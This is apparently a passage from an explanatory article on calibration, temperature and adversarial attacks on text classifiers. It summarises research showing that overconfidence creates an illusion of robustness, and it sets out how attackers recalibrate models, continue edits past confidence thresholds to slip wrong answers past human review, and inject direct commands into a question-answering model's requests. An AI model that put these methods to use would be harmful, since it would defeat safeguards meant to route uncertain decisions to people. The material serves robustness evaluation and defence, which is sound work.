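| Above 75% | 60 | 95% | 48 (80%) | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15, or 11 points. Overall accuracy is 74 percent and mean confidence is 81 percent, a gap of only 7 points, because the classifier is underconfident by 5 points in one bin and overconfident by 15 in the other, and these errors partly cancel. Using more bins or different boundaries can change the expected calibration error.

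The expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. The model's mean confidence was 97.08 percent and its accuracy was 88.96 percent, so its expected calibration error must be at least 8.1 percentage points.

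Good calibration does not make a classifier useful. A program that labels every SST-2 test sentence negative with a confidence of 50.1 percent is almost perfectly calibrated, since 912 of the 1,821 sentences are negative.

### Temperature

A simple way to change a classifier's confidence is to divide all its logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

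A temperature below 1 makes the classifier more confident, and one above 1 makes it less confident. Suppose the correct label has a logit of 2 and the other label a logit of 0, and an edit then lowers the 2 to 1:

| Temperature | Probability before the edit | Probability after the edit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 100 | 0.5050 | 0.5025 | 0.0025 |

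The edit changes the logits by the same amount in all three rows, but the probability falls 3,300 times as much at a temperature of 1 as at 0.1.

Dividing every logit by the same positive number, the temperature, keeps the logits in the same order, so changing the temperature doesn't change the label the classifier assigns to any text, original or altered. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy therefore can't depend on the temperature. If accuracy under attack changes with the temperature, the attack's search must have become better or worse.

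### How an attack loses its signal

TextFooler relies on falls in the correct label's probability both to rank words and to choose substitutes, so it needs visible differences between probabilities.

With two labels, the temperature affects TextFooler's word ranking only through rounding, because without rounding a larger fall in the margin always produces a larger fall in probability. Software commonly stores probabilities with only about seven significant digits, so at a temperature of 0.1, the 0.999999998 in the table rounds to exactly 1. If deleting a word lowers the margin from 2 to 1.8, the new probability also rounds to 1, and TextFooler gives the word an importance of zero. Many words can tie at zero, and TextFooler then has no basis for ranking them.

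Raina and colleagues compared the word rankings that attacks computed for an ordinary DeBERTa and for an overconfident copy of it. The two models give every text the same label, but the average correlation between their rankings was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the overconfident copy's narrow range of probabilities, which gives an attack a very noisy signal. For TextFooler, rounding probably explains much of the mismatch.

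Very high temperatures cause similar trouble by pushing all probabilities towards 50 percent. An underconfident copy of DeBERTa had an average confidence of 50.00007 percent on unaltered reviews. At the usual 32-bit precision, only about a dozen distinct numbers lie between that value and 50 percent.

### The illusion of robustness

Raina and colleagues call an apparent gain of this kind an illusion of robustness. To test for it, they attacked each model twice, once with its own probabilities and once after recalibrating them. These are the results for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, in percent and averaged over three training runs:

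| Model | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96 | 17.82 | 17.80 |
| The same model, made overconfident | 88.96 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| The same model, made underconfident | 88.96 | 20.98 | 21.89 |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 88.56 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| DDi-AT | 87.90 | 56.54 | 18.36 |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 88.59 | 58.02 | 17.73 |
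| Training at a temperature of 200, with gradient normalisation | 87.55 | 56.62 | 26.83 |

Making the ordinary model overconfident tripled its accuracy under TextFooler without changing a single label. Recalibration removed the whole gain.

To recalibrate a model, an attacker needs its logits and some unaltered, labelled texts. The attacker picks the temperature that minimises the sum of −log p_y over those texts, where p_y is the probability of the correct label. This sum penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the best temperature for an overconfident model is above 1. The attacker then runs TextFooler on a copy of the model at the new temperature and gives the resulting texts to the original model. Any text that fools the copy also fools the original, because the two always choose the same label.

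The procedure failed on the underconfident model. Its average confidence barely moved, and its accuracy under TextFooler remained above that of the ordinary model. Raina and colleagues think the right temperature was hard to find because it had to lie between 0 and 1, while an overconfident model can need any value above 1. They therefore attacked a validation set at different temperatures and searched for the one that gave the lowest accuracy. At that temperature, the underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler fell to 17.82 percent, the same as the ordinary model's.

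The second method is slower, and someone attacking a live service would have to send many similar queries, which the service might notice. The first method needs only predictions on ordinary texts. Raina and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include at least the first method. Since that method can fail, a researcher could also run the attack at several temperatures and count a text as correctly classified only if the attack fails at all of them.

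How much false robustness overconfidence creates depends on the attack and the data. Overconfidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 31.39 to only 37.71 percent under BAE, but from 20.11 to 65.60 percent under DeepWordBug. In a test on 1,000 AG News texts, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.63 to 84.79 percent, about nine points below clean accuracy. On tweets labelled with six emotions, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.77 to only 16.62 percent.

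An attacker who sees only rounded probabilities may be unable to recalibrate a model. As an alternative, Raina and colleagues attacked an ordinary DeBERTa and gave the resulting texts to the model trained with DDi-AT. That model labelled 52.47 percent of the TextFooler texts correctly, compared with 18.36 percent when the attack used the model's own recalibrated probabilities. Extreme confidence can therefore hinder some attackers, but it gives no protection against anyone who has the logits, and attacks that use only labels do not depend on probabilities.

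### Overconfidence as a side effect of training

DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training that generates several adversarial examples for each training text and combines their gradients into one weight update. It always rescales the combined gradient to the same length, a step called gradient normalisation. Training with DDi-AT unintentionally produced an overconfident model, with a mean confidence of 99.97 percent on unaltered reviews.

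Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the rescaling. When they instead used gradient clipping, a common practice that shortens only unusually long gradients, mean confidence was 97.16 percent. Ordinary training also produced overconfident models when they added gradient normalisation, as the table shows. A likely reason is that the gradient is small when the model already labels a batch of texts correctly, and stretching it to full length pushes the logits further apart than training otherwise would.

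The clearest comparison is for PGD training with and without gradient normalisation. Under the TextFooler attack, the model's accuracy appeared to be 58.02 percent with normalisation and 19.92 percent without it. After recalibration, the figures were 17.73 and 19.90 percent, so normalisation had made the defence look about three times as accurate under attack as it was.

More thorough adversarial training with DDi-AT did make the model more robust and its score more trustworthy. The main experiment used three steps to build each adversarial example and three examples per text. With seven steps and five examples, accuracy under PWWS was 31.68 percent before recalibration and 29.92 percent after it, compared with 20.42 percent for the ordinary model.

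### Training at a high temperature

Changing a classifier's temperature after training can't make it more robust, but using a different temperature during training might, because the model then learns different weights. If training divides the logits by 200, they have to be much further apart to produce the same probabilities. Raina and colleagues hoped that an attack would then need to move the logits further to change the label.

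On Rotten Tomatoes, training at a temperature of 200 gave 56.62 percent accuracy under TextFooler. This fell to 26.83 percent after recalibration, compared with 18.79 percent for the same training at a temperature of 1. About eight points of the gain therefore remained, while clean accuracy was one point lower. The three runs varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 4.57 points.

Training at a high temperature explains the large drop after recalibration. It produces widely spaced logits, so the model becomes extremely confident when softmax uses them at the usual temperature of 1. This overconfidence makes the model look more robust than it is, on top of any real improvement from the method.

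Raina and colleagues tried several temperatures on each of the other datasets, with mixed results. The figures here are all for DeBERTa under TextFooler after recalibration. On MRPC, the paraphrase task, accuracy rose from 38.83 percent at a temperature of 1 to 43.92 percent at 10, then fell to 31.88 percent at 50. On the tweets, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under attack from 6.53 to 11.82 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 92.72 to 85.67 percent.

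On the full AG News training set, high-temperature training made the model less robust. Accuracy under TextFooler attacks fell from 29.46 percent at a temperature of 1 to 23.50 percent at 20. When the researchers used only 10,000 of the training texts, the same change in temperature raised accuracy under attack from 32.33 to 38.33 percent. They do not know why the results differ on the full dataset.

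### The larger gains in a later benchmark

Wang and Lin report much larger gains from training at a temperature of 10. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rises from 6.59 to 41.63 percent. Their own variant, TTSO++, reaches 43.27 percent. They ran the attacks with TextAttack's default settings and do not describe any recalibration, so their published results do not show how much of the gain is real.

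Both studies tested temperature-based training on Rotten Tomatoes with the same three kinds of model. These are the accuracies under TextFooler, in percent:

| Model | Wang and Lin, undefended | Wang and Lin, temperature 10 | Raina and colleagues, temperature 1, recalibrated | Raina and colleagues, temperature 10, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.94 | 35.27 | 21.01 | 25.88 |
| RoBERTa | 6.75 | 42.40 | 17.01 | 21.96 |
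| DeBERTa | 9.94 | 47.84 | 18.79 | 23.23 |

The gains are 31 to 38 points in Wang and Lin's experiments and 4 to 5 points in the experiments with recalibration. The studies also differ in other ways, including the version of DeBERTa and the details of training. Even the models without a defence score quite differently, so we can't subtract one gain from the other to measure the illusion. But Raina and colleagues also saw a gain of over 30 points before they recalibrated.

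Wang and Lin attribute the success of these methods to softer predictions, which they say counteract the illusion of robustness. That explanation fits only if the classifier also uses the high temperature during an attack, but they describe temperature scaling only as part of training. If the attacked model uses a temperature of 1, its predictions should be sharper than usual. Attacking the same models at several temperatures would show whether the explanation is correct.

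TTSO++ adjusts the temperature for each training text:

T = T_base + α × H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the label probabilities, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. Wang and Lin write in one passage that uncertain predictions get a lower temperature, but the formula gives them a higher one. The adjustment is also tiny, because they set T_base to 10 and α to 0.5. With two labels, H(p) is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. With BERT on SST-2, the variant beats plain temperature scaling by 30 sentences out of 1,821, a lead that differences between training runs could explain.

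### Abstaining when confidence is low

A service can use confidence as a safeguard by acting only on answers that score above a threshold and sending the rest to a person. This practice, called abstention in machine learning, can stop some attacks because classifiers tend to give attacked texts lower confidence scores. Raina and colleagues report that the ordinary DeBERTa's mean confidence falls from 97.08 percent on unaltered reviews to 86.04 percent on reviews altered by PWWS.

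Part of this fall in confidence comes from the attack's stopping rule. With two labels, the prediction flips once the wrong label gets just over 50 percent, and the attack normally stops there. TextFooler also favors substitutes that keep the sentence closest to the original, so it can pass over one that would make the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

The average confidence is still high at 86.04 percent, so at least about 30 percent of the attacked reviews must have a confidence above 0.8. If 70 percent had a confidence of 0.8 and the rest had a confidence of 1, the average would be 86 percent. The classifier labels only 20.42 percent of reviews correctly under PWWS. Even if all of those have a confidence above 0.8, about a tenth of the attacked reviews are labeled incorrectly with a confidence above 0.8. The true share could be much larger.

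An attacker who knows about the threshold can also keep changing the text after the label flips. In the film review example, the margin starts at 1.5 and has to fall by 1.5 to flip the label. To give the wrong label a probability of 0.8, it has to fall by 2.89, to −1.39. The threshold nearly doubles the distance in this case, which makes the attack harder, but the attacker can use the same method and make more changes. The extra changes use more queries and make it more likely that the text's correct label will change.

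Accuracy among the accepted answers is a poor summary of how well a threshold works under attack. The following numbers are invented, for 100 texts and a threshold of 0.8:

| | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Sent to a person | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85 | 3 | 12 | 96.6% |
| Attack stops at the first flip | 25 | 20 | 55 | 55.6% |
| Attack continues past the threshold | 25 | 50 | 25 | 33.3% |
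| Attack lowers confidence only | 8 | 0 | 92 | 100% |

In the last row, every accepted answer is right, but people have to handle 92 of the 100 texts. An evaluation should report the first three columns, each as a share of the whole test set. It should also state whether the attack was designed to get past the threshold.

The right threshold depends on the temperature. The overconfident copy of DeBERTa had a mean confidence of 99.95 percent on attacked reviews, so by the same reasoning as before, at most one in 400 of those reviews could have had a confidence of 0.8 or less. A threshold of 0.8 would stop almost none of them, although it might be useful with the ordinary model. With two labels, a service can avoid this problem by sending a fixed share of its answers, those with the lowest confidence, to a person, because the temperature does not change the order of the answers except through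 rounding.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

The last row of the table describes an attack on confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 100 texts correctly with a mean confidence of 95 percent, and an attacker lowers that mean to 55 percent without changing any label. Accuracy under attack is still 100 percent and the attack success rate is zero, but the expected calibration error rises from 5 to 45 points, and a confidence threshold of 0.8 would reject most or all of the texts.

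Attackers can also raise the confidence of a wrong answer. If a filter labels a spam message legitimate with a confidence of 0.55, a service that sends anything below 0.8 to a person will have it reviewed. Changing a few words might raise the confidence to 0.85 and get the message through. Standard attack software would miss this because it skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong.

When a chat model's provider doesn't expose token probabilities, a user can prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage. That percentage is generated text and may not match the probability of the label, so it needs its own calibration test. If the model mostly gives round numbers such as 90 or 95, small edits to the input will often leave the number unchanged. An attack guided by stated confidence could then fail for the same reason as one guided by extreme probabilities, making the model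 look more robust than it is.

### A threshold tested in 2026

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a confidence threshold on Jev, a model that answers questions about a text with typed decisions. A typed decision is a probability that a statement is true, a choice from given options or a level on an ordered scale. Choices and levels come with a confidence score. Each request includes its own question and options, so Jev is not an ordinary text classifier, but a choice from fixed options is very similar to a label. Its developer trained it to give calibrated decisions.

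The benchmark has 862 questions. For most of the 12 kinds of attack, a language model proposes edits, Jev answers the edited request, and the search uses the change in Jev's probabilities to guide the next proposals. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if Jev's original answer was correct and a review by language models finds that the edits did not change the correct answer. The review removed 28 percent of the 7,802 altered requests.

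The attacks flipped 46.3 percent of Jev's correct decisions, while repeating the requests unaltered flipped only 0.17 percent. Synonyms, paraphrases and reordered options each flipped at most 9.1 percent, but adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer flipped 77.2 percent, and adding a direct command flipped 92.0 percent. Most of the successful attacks therefore changed the text far more visibly than TextFooler does.

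With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the attacks caused the service to send a person 41.3 percent of the decisions it would otherwise have executed. Of the decisions it still executed, 23.5 percent were wrong. If these all come from the group that the service would have executed without the attacks, then for every 100 decisions in that group, the service sent about 41 to a person, executed 14 that were wrong and executed 45 that were correct.

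These attacks were not designed to pass the threshold. The search stopped once Jev's answer was wrong by a margin of 0.1, which with two options means probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. If the search had continued until Jev's confidence exceeded 0.8, the service would probably have executed more wrong decisions.

The extra work for people is itself a harm. Hu and colleagues list it as one of an attacker's two possible goals, along with causing a wrong decision. At the rate they measured, if an attacker altered 500 requests that a service would normally handle automatically, about 200 would go to its staff, even if the attacker was only trying to change the answers.
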